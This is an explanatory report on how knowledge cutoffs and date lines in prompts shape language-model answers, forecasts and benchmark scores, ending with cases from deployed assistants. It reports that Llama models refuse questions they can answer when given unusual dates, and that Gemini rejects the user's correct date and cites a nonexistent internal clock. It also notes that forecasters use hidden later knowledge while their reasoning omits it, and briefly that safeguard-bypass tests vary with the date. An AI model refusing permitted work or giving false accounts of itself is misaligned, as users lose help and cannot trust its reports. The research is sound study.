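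The stated cutoff can still change what a model will answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a test of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they had met on November 15. GPT-4o may have known about the meeting and withheld it because of the earlier cutoff. But newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, so the model could have guessed the date, and the paper does not treat this single example as proof.

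Some developers state a cutoff that is too early because they consider that mistake safer for users. In a backtest, a cutoff that is too early is riskier than one that is too late, because it lets the test include outcomes that were in the model's training data. A cutoff that is too late only leaves the researcher with fewer usable months.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model knows nothing later. It suggests testing forecasts only on events from at least a few months after the stated date, or from after the model's release. The release date is safer, as GPT-6 Astra shows. Its stated cutoff is April 30, 2026, but OpenAI has disclosed that it collected some of the training data as late as August 6, four weeks before it released the model on September 3.

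## Asking a model to answer as if it were an earlier date

Researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events often tell it to answer as of an earlier date. The instruction resembles the date line in an assistant's prompt, which tells the model the current date, but it asks the model to play someone at an earlier date who cannot know what happened next. The model therefore has to leave out everything it learned about later years.

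### Why the prompt alone does not show which is meant

The same prompt can call for different answers depending on why it gives an earlier date. Suppose the prompt gives the date as June 1, 2015, and the user asks whether EU citizens will be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. If the date comes from a faulty clock, the useful answer is no, because free movement ended at the start of 2021. If the user wants an answer as of 2015, it is yes, because the Brexit referendum was still a year away.

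This problem arises only when the supplied date is earlier than the model's cutoff. Such a date cannot be the real present, so it must be either a mistake or a pretence. The fixed 2024 date in OpenAI's simple-evals software looks like a mistake, while *ViAdminShift* deliberately uses a date before Vietnam's reform. A developer can remove the doubt by giving the model both the real date and the pretended one.

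### Why forecasters and historians want the role

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take years. Backtests avoid the wait by using past events, but the events that a model has not already learned about are running out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and therefore the fewest usable questions. A fair comparison of several models needs questions about events after all their cutoffs, which leaves even fewer. If a prompt could make a model ignore the outcomes it knows, decades of past events would become usable.

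Historians have a different reason to do this, because they cannot rerun the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) gives the example of the New Woman novel, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A researcher could train one model with those novels and one without, then compare the models' opinions. *Chronologic* (2026) tests this kind of role by asking models to answer like "an American fashion writer in the 1870s". It is also meant for ordinary users, who may be misled when they ask a model what Victorians thought.

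### Naming a year to get that year's facts

When a user wants the facts for a particular year, a model can give them without pretending to live in that year. *Set the Clock* tested this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The main model was Meta's Llama 2 70B. Its training data ends in September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

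The researchers tried to get the model to answer as if it were 2021 or 2022. The table shows how closely its answers matched the correct ones for each year, scored from 0 to 100 by how many words they share.

| Method | Target 2021 | Target 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No year given | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Year named in the prompt | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Five example answers from the target year, year not named | 25.0 | 27.6 |
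| Both | 25.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers from the target year | 29.2 | 27.9 |

Naming the year gave about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning for 2021 and 67% for 2022. Five examples with no year attached worked at least as well for 2022, so the model could infer which year to use.

All the scores are low, partly because the model had learned many of the answers only for other years. The model fine-tuned to 2022 scored 55.4 when answers correct for any year since 2000 were accepted, about twice its score for 2022 alone. Fine-tuning could also shift the model to an earlier year, and a version trained on answers from 2010 scored up to 2.8 times as high on that year's answers as the original model. The easiest year to target was 2019, probably because the training data contained more text from that year than from 2022.

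### Prompts that set a false cutoff

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two prompts that give a model a false cutoff. For a cutoff of 2018, the first tells the model to use only what was public before 2018 and says its memory ends on December 31, 2017. It also tells the model to assume it has "never learned" anything later, however obvious it seems. The second lets the model reason silently but forbids it to use any later event or trend. Both ask for an answer without an explanation, and neither gives a current date.

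The researchers tested these prompts on three sets of questions, which they wrote largely with GPT-4o and then checked by hand:

- Factual (675 questions): yes-or-no questions whose answer changed after an event. Asked whether women can compete in Olympic shooting, a model with a 1956 cutoff should answer no.
- Semantic (303 questions): words with new or changed meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the ticking of a clock.
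- Counterfactual (689 questions): outcomes that a later event changed. With a 2018 cutoff, the model should put the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it should know nothing of the pandemic that delayed them. The question about working in the UK comes from this set.

The prompted cutoff succeeded on 82.5% of factual, 70.0% of semantic and 19.2% of counterfactual questions, averaged over both prompts and three models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B). The researchers also tried two models that reason before answering. The table shows results with the first prompt.

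| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons first) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasons first) | 90% | 57% | 48% |

The factual result is weaker evidence than it seems that models can ignore what they know. The training data contains the older answer and often the year when it changed, so a model can answer correctly by recalling history, as it could in *Set the Clock*. The counterfactual questions are harder because the expected answer is something that never happened. Every report of the Tokyo Games themselves puts them in 2021, so the model has to set that aside and work out what people expected in 2018. Reasoning gives it a chance to do so, and Gao and colleagues explain the reasoning models' better scores the same way.

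The semantic score is hard to interpret. The researchers turned each answer and each reference definition into a list of numbers and measured how similar they were. They then calculated

*s* = sim(answer, old meaning) / (sim(answer, old meaning) + sim(answer, new meaning)).

A question counts as a success if *s* is at all higher with the cutoff prompt than without it. If the prompt only reworded the answers at random, *s* would rise about half the time, so 70% may be only a modest improvement.

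Some questions are also faulty. In one published example, a model with no cutoff prompt is supposed to say that Greenland is part of the European Economic Community, but Greenland left in 1985. Another example counts "gradual growth" as the correct 2021 forecast for Nvidia's 2023 share price, which is a matter of opinion.

### Retesting the prompted cutoff

For the factual and counterfactual questions, Gao and colleagues counted a success whenever the cutoff prompt changed the model's answer. But if a question has more than two options, the new answer can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a stricter score for the counterfactual set, which counts only the answer that is correct for the false cutoff.

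Asai and colleagues got very different results from the earlier ones. With the same first prompt, GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of counterfactual questions by the old measure, compared with 14% before, and on just over 50% by the stricter one. Its factual score fell from 86% to 65%. They kept only the factual and counterfactual questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff prompt, which explains part of the difference. A model that never learned that the Games moved to 2021 answers 2020 with or without the prompt, and the old measure counts that as a failure. But removing such questions should have raised the factual score too. The gap between factual and counterfactual questions is therefore much less certain than the 2025 averages suggest.

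Asai and colleagues also improved results by asking the model to restate its cutoff in one short sentence, then write a sentence of relevant facts with their years, and only then answer. On the strict counterfactual score, this raised GPT-4o from 51% to 66% and Llama 3.3 70B from 39% to 59%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score to 25%. They suggest that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recall what happened after the cutoff. The reasoning models did well in the earlier test, so training a model to reason and asking an ordinary model to reason may have opposite effects on this task.

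Another test asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set between zero and nine years before the event. The first prompt succeeded 67% of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. The combined method averaged almost 90%. But the correct answer was always no, so a method that made the model deny more events would also have scored well.

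### Forecasts that still use the outcome

Even when a prompt changes a model's answer, the model's forecast can still benefit from later knowledge without mentioning it. Li, Wang and colleagues tested for this using nine models and 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs and 276 resolved after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and asked for the probability of each event.

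Each forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 90% for an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction had worked perfectly, the models should have done about equally well on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covers elections and wars so heavily.

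The two groups are not quite comparable. A forecaster who knew nothing after January 2023 would predict at most about 15 months ahead for the first group and at least two years ahead for the second, so some gap would remain. A smaller comparison deals with this better. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could know about, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. This is good evidence of leaked knowledge, though it comes from only two models.

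Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal the leak. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing after the false cutoff, yet the gap remained. It was larger for the three models trained to reason (0.097) than for the other six (0.067). Qian and colleagues found much the same with single facts. When given a false date, GPT-5 dropped most of its claims to know the answers, but its accuracy was almost unchanged.

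A stale date line may therefore lead a model to give an outdated answer to a simple question, such as which province a ward belongs to, while its knowledge of later events still affects its judgement on harder ones.

The small models trained only on older text are too weak for most forecasting, but *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing them with ordinary models of similar size to estimate how much hindsight helps. *DatedGPT* (2026) made a similar comparison for trading, in which its instruction-tuned model earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20 without later knowledge and 3.65 with it.

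### How a false date brings in later knowledge

Naming a date can also make a model use more of what it knows about the period. Jia tested this in HindsightBench by giving 15 models a monthly snapshot of US economic data, using the figures as first published, and asking for eight predictions about the market. Each snapshot came in four versions:

- with its date and other background that could identify the month
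- with the date but without the background
- with neither
- with a false date, usually 66 months away from the real one

Jia calculated the share of answers in which the models expected prices to fall, and subtracted the share for 36 calm months from the share for 11 crisis months, such as late 2008. For the false dates, Jia calculated this gap twice, once with the answers sorted by the false date and once by the real date of the data. Suppose a model expects a fall in 55% of answers labelled as crisis months and 15% of those labelled as calm, a gap of 40 points. If the gap is only 5 points when the same answers are sorted by real date, the false date accounts for the other 35.

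This effect was 49.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Claude Sonnet 5. When given figures from one period and a date from another, these models made the gloomy predictions that suited the date. In the most affected models, 86 to 100% of the answers mentioned the false year. Someone in September 2008 could not have known how the next six months would go, so the date was helping to introduce the later knowledge it was meant to exclude.

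The date alone made predictions gloomier for crisis months in all six models from 2026 and four of five from 2025. It had no clear effect in the three 2024 models that could be measured. The strongest evidence from 2024 comes from Llama 3.1 70B, which could recall market outcomes up to its stated cutoff, but its predictions did not become gloomier when it was given a crisis date. Jia could not tell whether newer training text or newer training methods caused the change.

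Removing the date does not fully solve the problem either. For GPT-5.4 mini, the other background in the prompt had a larger effect (19.4 points) than the date (14.4 points). The size of the date effect also depended on the numerical precision of the stored weights. For one Qwen model, it fell from 19.3 points to 5.6 at higher precision, though the effect of false dates persisted. Almost all the results come from one kind of task, but a smaller check on government bonds mostly agreed with them.

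### Sounding like someone from 1914

Historians need a model that writes and thinks like someone from the period and leaves out later facts. Underwood and colleagues told GPT-4o that a passage came from a book published in a given year, such as 1913, and asked it to continue in the same style. A smaller model, trained to estimate when a text was written, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help.

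In another test, experts judged answers to questions about topics that people understood differently in 1914, such as the cause of the disease beriberi. They found 64% of GPT-4o's answers plausible for the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about 200 period passages, which cost $29.50, raised its figure to 80%. When asked to pick the real period text from four answers, the experts chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. Even specialists found the answers difficult to judge and often had to look things up.

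Depending on the model, up to 20% of the answers contained remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". Nobody in 1914 would have written this, because it requires knowing what people discovered later. The model had followed the date but still wrote from a later point of view.

*TimeCapsule* (2026) goes further by training a model only on British-style sources from 1800 to 1875, such as novels, parliamentary records and periodicals. Underwood and colleagues tried a similar model, trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the period's style closely but wrote less coherently than GPT-4o. They also doubt that any model can play the role perfectly, because there are no real conversations between a person of 1914 and a twenty-first-century questioner to learn from.

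## How the date line affects answers that do not depend on the date

A date line can change a model's answer to an arithmetic problem or an anatomy question, even though the right answer is the same every day. The model calculates the probability of each next token from all the text before it, including the date, so a different date shifts the probabilities slightly. If one token is far more likely than the others, the shift makes no difference. If two are almost equally likely, the shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

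Some users suspected an effect like this in December 2023, when ChatGPT seemed to become lazier. One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work around the holidays. The developer Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one with May as the current month and one with December. He collected 477 answers for each, and the December answers were about 5% shorter on average, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* still rightly called the theory unproven. Lynch compared only two months, so his test shows that the date line affected the answers but not that holidays were the reason, since other pairs of months, such as April and October, might have differed just as much.

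In 2026, two studies tested many more dates and questions. In September, *Dating the Model* concluded that the date changes scores more than other known technical causes do. In November, Zahran and colleagues found that moving the date by one day had about the same effect as changing one ordinary software setting.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so its answers differ from run to run. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that companies' APIs still give varying answers at temperature zero. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*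 (2026), a prompt can produce different text depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with others.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum. The order depends partly on the batch size, the number of prompts the computer handles at once. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word.

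One study tested four models with 12 combinations of batch size, type of graphics processor and number of processors. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's score had a standard deviation of 0.94 points with a common 16-bit number format and 0.13 points with a more precise 32-bit one. A model that reasons at length before answering varied more, by about 9 points on one set of competition problems, because small differences early in a long answer can grow.

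Both date studies kept the hardware and batch size fixed, and both got identical output when they repeated a run with the same date. The repeats rule out randomness between runs, but showing that the date matters more than any other small change to the prompt takes a separate comparison.

### Nine models under every date of 2024

*Dating the Model* tested nine open models with 4 billion to 120 billion weights. The researchers put a current-date line in the system prompt, set it to each day of 2024, and kept everything else the same. They also had gpt-oss-120b check whether the test questions depended on the date, and it classified none as date-dependent.

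For multiple-choice questions, each model's answer was read directly from the probabilities of the four letters, so no randomness was involved. For school mathematics, programming and translation, the models wrote out their answers. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores on its best and worst dates.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | GPQA (graduate science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (Python functions) |
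|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.11 | 4.53 | 9.85 | 7.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.46 | 3.54 | 7.58 | 5.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.75 | 3.03 | 8.33 | 6.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.38 | 4.04 | 3.03 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.46 | 2.53 | 6.06 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 2.11 | 2.43 | 4.55 | 1.83 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.40 | 3.51 | 3.03 | 1.83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.49 | 4.55 | 12.88 | 7.32 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.51 | 6.06 | 14.42 | 6.71 |

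The gap reached 6 points on multiple choice, 14 on mathematics and 7 on code. The largest model had the widest gaps on three of the four tests. These differences can change a ranking. On MMLU, Qwen3-Next came first and gpt-oss-120b second when the date was set to June 26, 2024, but they swapped places when it was set to June 27.

No date was good for every model. The researchers found no consistent rise or fall in scores over the year, and a date that helped a model on one test did not reliably help it on another or help other models. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

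The answers that changed were mostly ones the model was unsure of. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 84% on MMLU questions that it answered the same way all year, and 42% on questions where its answer changed with the date. Adding five worked examples to the prompt only reduced the average multiple-choice gap from 2.52 points to 2.27. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on MMLU made its scores vary more, which fits the explanation that small differences grow as the text gets longer.

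The results for mathematics, code and translation have a weakness that the multiple-choice results don't. The models wrote these answers at their default temperature with a fixed random seed, which makes the software repeat the same sequence of random choices. But once a new date changes one token, the remaining choices apply to different text, and the rest of the answer is in effect a new attempt at the problem. A new seed would also produce new attempts, but none of the paper's comparisons changes the seed. Some of the 14-point gap is therefore probably ordinary variation between attempts.

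The mathematics test may also have used only about a tenth of GSM8K's 1,319 questions, since eight of the nine gaps in that column are whole multiples of 1/132. If so, Llama 3.1 8B's gap of 9.85 points is a difference of 13 answers.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over one week in December 2025, leaving the system prompt empty so that only OpenAI supplied the date. Its scores varied by up to 4 points. They ran every test twice for each date and got the same score both times, which is good evidence that the variation did not come from random differences between runs. But the researchers could not choose the date and had to test each one on the day itself, so any other change OpenAI made overnight would have looked like an effect of the date.

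### How the gap grows with the number of dates

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of dates compared, even if the date has no effect. If ten people each toss a coin 100 times, their highest and lowest counts of heads will usually be further apart than two people's counts, and the gap is usually wider still with hundreds of people. *Dating the Model* compares 366 dates, so some of the gap between its best and worst scores is expected from chance alone.

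Its figures for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU show how much this matters. The standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the dates was 0.78% of its average. The model scored 67.0% with no date in the prompt, so the standard deviation is about

0.0078 × 67.0 ≈ 0.52 points.

If the scores followed a bell curve, the expected gap between the highest and lowest would depend on the number of dates as follows.

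| Dates compared | Expected gap | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 standard deviations | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2.97 standard deviations | 1.5 |
| 366 | 5.9 standard deviations | 3.1 |

The researchers measured a gap of 2.11 points across the year, smaller than the bell curve predicts. Probably only a limited number of questions are close enough to a tie for the date to matter, so the score cannot move very far. Still, a 2-point gap is what one would expect over a year from a score that typically moves by about half a point. Scores on two random days would usually differ by well under one point.

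The gap still shows how much bad luck or selective reporting could change a score. A company that tested its model every day and published the best result would gain about that much from the date. But the gap isn't a good estimate of how much the date changes an ordinary published score.

### Counting the answers that flip

Zahran and colleagues gave six models 96 questions from each of four tests: GSM8K, HumanEval, a part of MMLU covering four subjects, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as "use no commas". All the models used greedy decoding, so the problem with random seeds does not arise. The researchers asked each question under nine plausible dates, a baseline in mid-2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. For every pair of dates, they calculated the share of questions that a model got right under one date and wrong under the other. They call this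 share churn, and it does not grow with the number of dates.

Churn had a median of 6.6% across the 24 combinations of model and test. The score itself moved by a median of only 2.3 points. On a 96-question test, 6.6% is about six questions. Suppose the model gets 70 right under one date. Under another date, four of those answers become wrong and two wrong answers become right, so the model now gets

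70 − 4 + 2 = 68.

Six answers have flipped, but the score has fallen by only two questions, or about 2 points.

If the six flips were random, each equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the score would change by 1.9 questions on average, close to what the researchers measured. The date therefore seems to change which questions a model gets right without making it better or worse overall. On a longer test, a larger share of the flips would cancel out. With 1,000 questions and the same flip rate, about 66 answers would flip, but the score would typically change by only 0.65 percentage points.

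Flip rates varied widely around the median, both between models and between tests. Mistral Small had the lowest average rate, at 2.7%, and SmolLM3 the highest, at 15.9%. On HumanEval, SmolLM3 flipped 20.5% of the problems while its score moved by 3.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the score would see little sign that the set of failed problems had changed noticeably.

Churn also understates how much the answers change, because it counts only switches between right and wrong. Depending on the model, the wording of the final answer differed between two plausible dates 38 to 81% of the time. When another model, GPT-5.4, compared differing IFEval answers without being told which date each came from, it preferred one of them in 61 to 73% of comparisons. Safety test results, such as whether a known way around a model's safeguards still worked, also changed with the date.

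Zahran and colleagues then looked for plausible dates that made a model perform significantly worse than at its baseline date. They tested the eight random dates and, for each model, the six dates from 2024 to 2026 that changed its output most. To test whether a loss was significant, they counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, then calculated how often a split at least that uneven would occur if both changes were equally likely. No loss was significant after they corrected for the number of dates tested.

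The largest loss, 12.5 points, came from gpt-oss-20b on IFEval with the date set to February 2, 2024. Twenty-two answers became wrong and ten became right, mostly because the model failed to finish more often. The number of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 28 to 42. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 5% of the time, which is weak evidence because the researchers made 144 such comparisons. Tests of 96 questions can also miss small losses.

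This is consistent with the large gaps in *Dating the Model*, because scores at two extreme dates can differ much more from each other than either does from the baseline. When Zahran and colleagues compared the most different pair of dates for each model and test in their own data, the median score difference rose from 2.3 points to 6.2. For gpt-oss-20b on IFEval, the difference was 24 points, with scores of 49.0% and 72.9% on either side of a 61.5% baseline.

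### The date compared with the batch size

*Dating the Model* compared the date with other causes of variation, using Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. The figures are standard deviations as a percentage of the average score:

- Date, 366 values: 0.78%
- Batch size, eight values from 1 to 128: 0.61%
- Number format, three values: 0.52%
- Type of graphics processor, three values: 0.48%
- Order of the answer options, five random orders: 0.75%
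- Wording of the system prompt, six versions: 0.78%

The paper concludes that the date has a larger effect than batch size, number format or hardware. The difference between the date and batch size is small, with standard deviations of about 0.52 and 0.41 points. The estimate for batch size is also imprecise because it comes from only eight batch sizes. If those scores varied like random draws from a normal distribution, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.2%, a range that includes the figure for the date. Rewording the system prompt changed the model's scores by the same amount as changing the date, which shows that the date has no special effect on this model.

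Zahran and colleagues tested all six of their models to compare the effect of moving the date forward by one day, in three places on the calendar, with the effect of reducing the batch size from 32 to 8 while keeping the date fixed. The median churn was 4.3% for the one-day change and 4.2% for the batch size change. The table gives each model's average over the four tests.

| Model | Batch size changed | Date moved by one day | Two plausible dates |
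|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.4% | 16.0% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8.6% | 8.9% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.5% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model on which both compared the effects of the date and the batch size. In *Dating the Model*, the date's effect on it was 28% larger than the batch size's. In the table, two plausible dates flipped 34% more of its answers than the change in batch size did. The two effects are nearly equal for SmolLM3, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-20b, so a result from one Llama model was a poor basis for a general claim.

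Two consecutive days flip fewer answers in Llama because its output depends largely on the month, which consecutive days usually share. For the two Llama models, the month accounted for 41 to 63% of the variation in how far a date shifted the output, and January dates shifted Llama 3.2 3B's output five times as much as its median date did. January might stand out because it is close to Llama's stated cutoff of December 2023, or because it is the month furthest from the July baseline, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. For Mistral the year mattered most, so a search for a seasonal effect like the one users suspected in ChatGPT would give very different results in different models.

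Even where the date and the batch size affect answers equally, the date is harder to control, because researchers choose the batch size, while a template that reads the clock changes the date automatically.

### Llama and dates far from its cutoff

Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million dates, from the year 0 to the year 9999, for those that changed each model's output most. For four of the six models, even these dates caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The two Llama models did much worse on some of them. With the date set to January 17, 3846, Llama 3.1 8B went from 68 correct answers on the MMLU questions to 33, a loss of 36.5 points. With May 1, 1342, it lost 28.1 points on GSM8K. Llama 3.2 3B lost 18.8 points on MMLU with February 25, 1941, and 20.8 on IFEval with September 28, 1963.

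Most of these losses came from refusals. Of the 36 MMLU answers that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong only in 3846, 33 contained wording typical of a refusal. Some of its answers questioned the date, pointing out that the cutoff was December 2023 but the current year was 3846. For Llama 3.2 3B the researchers read all 41 answers that became wrong on MMLU and IFEval under two dates in 1963:

- 25 were refusals, of which six mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff
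- 10 were ordinary wrong answers
- 6 added a remark that broke one of the IFEval instructions

The last six answers include the one that called July 1, 1963, invalid because that date came before the computer. The user had asked for a reply without commas, and this remark contained commas.

When the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting Llama 3.2 3B write a reply, the drop in its MMLU score under the 1941 date shrank from 18.8 points to 5.2. The direct test had a lower baseline score, so the comparison is not exact, but it supports the view that most of the original drop came from the model declining to give answers it could still identify.

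The model may have refused when the date was set to 1941 or 1963 because those years come before its stated cutoff. The researchers tested this explanation on Llama 3.2 3B by changing the cutoff line.

| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU, date in 1941 | Loss on IFEval, date in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Deleted | 7.3 points | 3.1 points |
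| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 points | 12.5 points |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 puts it before the supplied date, as in normal use, and removes most of the loss. Deleting the line also helps a lot. Both results support the explanation, but the last row doesn't fit it. A cutoff in 3000 also falls after the supplied date, but the loss is much smaller than with the original line, so the order of the two dates is only part of the cause. Each figure comes from 96 questions, so a difference of 4 points is only four answers, and the researchers treat the table as a rough guide.

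Other results also don't fit a simple rule. Llama 3.1 8B's worst date was in 3846, long after its cutoff. With the date set to July 14 of that year, it answered one more MMLU question correctly than at baseline. Something about the exact combination of day, month and year triggered the refusals. The other four templates also state a cutoff, but the models that use them showed no such pattern, even with dates before their cutoffs. The largest loss among these models was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on IFEval with the date December 31, 2016. It came mainly from answers that never finished, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

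Few deployed systems will receive a date in 1342 or 3846. A faulty clock is more likely to give January 1, 1970 or January 1, 2000, which are common starting points for computer clocks. Zahran and colleagues tried both, and the models' scores rose or fell by no more than about 6 points, much as they did with random dates. The results for extreme dates matter mainly because they show that a few tokens in the system prompt can make a model refuse questions it can answer.

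### Fixing the date and reporting it

*Dating the Model* recommends removing the date line from the prompt where possible and leaving the rest of the template unchanged. Otherwise, it recommends fixing the date and publishing it with the results. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing the date, saving it with every result and trained model, and reporting it alongside settings such as the random seed. They suggest reporting how often a model refuses, since a refusal otherwise looks like a wrong answer.

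Reporting the date used in an evaluation takes almost no effort. Another researcher who uses the same date, software and hardware should get the same answers, and any change in the score will come from something they meant to change. Reporting the date would also have made Llama's outdated default of July 2024 visible in published work.

Fixing the date makes a score repeatable, but the choice of date still affects it. When *Dating the Model* ran its multiple-choice tests without a date line, every score fell within the range it had found across the year. Leaving out the date is therefore one more version of the prompt, which also arbitrarily affects which answers come out right when the model's top choices are close. No date suits all models, so testing two models on the same fixed date can still favour one by luck.

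Running the test on several dates and averaging the scores deals with this better. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, an average over nine random dates would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 points instead of 0.52, but would take nine times as much computation. Averaging over dates would not reduce the larger uncertainty from using few questions. A score of 70% on 96 questions has a standard error of about 4.7 points from the choice of questions alone, twice the typical change between two dates.

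The remedy also depends on controlling the whole prompt. When a provider adds the date on its own servers, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.1 test, a researcher can record the date but cannot hold it constant or remove it. Even with a downloaded model, a test on one date shows only how the model performs with that date line in its prompt. In an assistant, the line usually changes every day, so some of the answers that were right in the test will be wrong for users.

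## Deployed assistants that disputed the date or treated it as fiction

Users of deployed assistants usually report date problems through screenshots and forum posts. They share strange conversations rather than ordinary ones, and they rarely have the full prompt or repeat a conversation with only the date changed.

These reports are still useful because they often include the model's explanation of why it rejected a date, which a test score leaves out. The explanations differ depending on whether the model was given no date or was given the correct one and still disputed it.

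### Coding agents that wrote the wrong year

The simplest failures happen when software doesn't tell the assistant the date. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent. In *Cursor doesn't know the date*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the agent kept putting the wrong day and year in the "last updated" lines of developer documentation. When the user asked for the day, date and time, the agent said it was Wednesday, February 14, 2024, then added that it had no access to the current time. A reply uses March 3, 2025 as an example of the current date, so the agent was probably about a year behind.

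February 14, 2024 was a Wednesday, so the answer looks as if it came from a calendar. In a chat, the agent follows the date with a warning not to trust it, but in a file it writes only the date, so people who read the documentation later have no reason to doubt it.

The cause is fairly clear in this case. In *Agent doesn't know what day it is*, another thread on the same forum, someone who seems to be on Cursor's staff confirms that the editor does not pass the current date or time to the agent, calls this expected behaviour, and points to an open feature request.

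A coding agent can usually get the right date by running a command on the user's computer. One user therefore wrote a rule telling the agent to run `date` at the start of each session. Another objected that this uses up a request whenever a file needs a date. A third set up a scheduled job that rewrites one of Cursor's rule files with the current time, which puts the date in the prompt without the agent doing anything. All three had to notice the problem first. The agent is unlikely to check the clock unprompted, judging by how seldom models called the date tool in *ViAdminShift*.

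One reply in the first thread claimed that no model can give today's date through an API, but GPT-5 gave the right date through OpenAI's API in August 2025. Cursor lets users choose between models from several companies, so it could produce correct dates with one model and wrong ones with another.

### Gemini 2.5 and the user's "wrong" clock

Without a date line, a model may also reject correct dates in the conversation. In the first post of *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user describes fixing a script with the model's help. The script's output contained dates from 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini called them far in the future and attributed them to a faulty clock on the user's machine.

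The user asked about this, and Gemini apologised, but only for the word "far". It now wrote that April 3, 2025 was about a year away. When the user replied that April 3, 2025 was today, the model's reasoning listed four possible explanations:

- The user had made a typing error (most likely).
- The user sincerely believed it was 2025 (less likely).
- The user was testing the model.
- The user's computer had the wrong date.

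The list did not include the possibility that Gemini had the wrong year. The model then told the user that, according to its "internal system clock", it was April 3, 2024.

A model has no internal clock. In this answer, Gemini kept the day and month the user had just given and replaced only the year. It had apparently learned to assume a year but not a day, which fits the tests in which models without a date line name a year close to their cutoff.

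The error can also disrupt work that has nothing to do with dates. Another user in the thread asked for help with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers, and reported that the model kept blaming the problem on a wrong date in the user's environment. Anyone who trusted it would look for a fault that did not exist.

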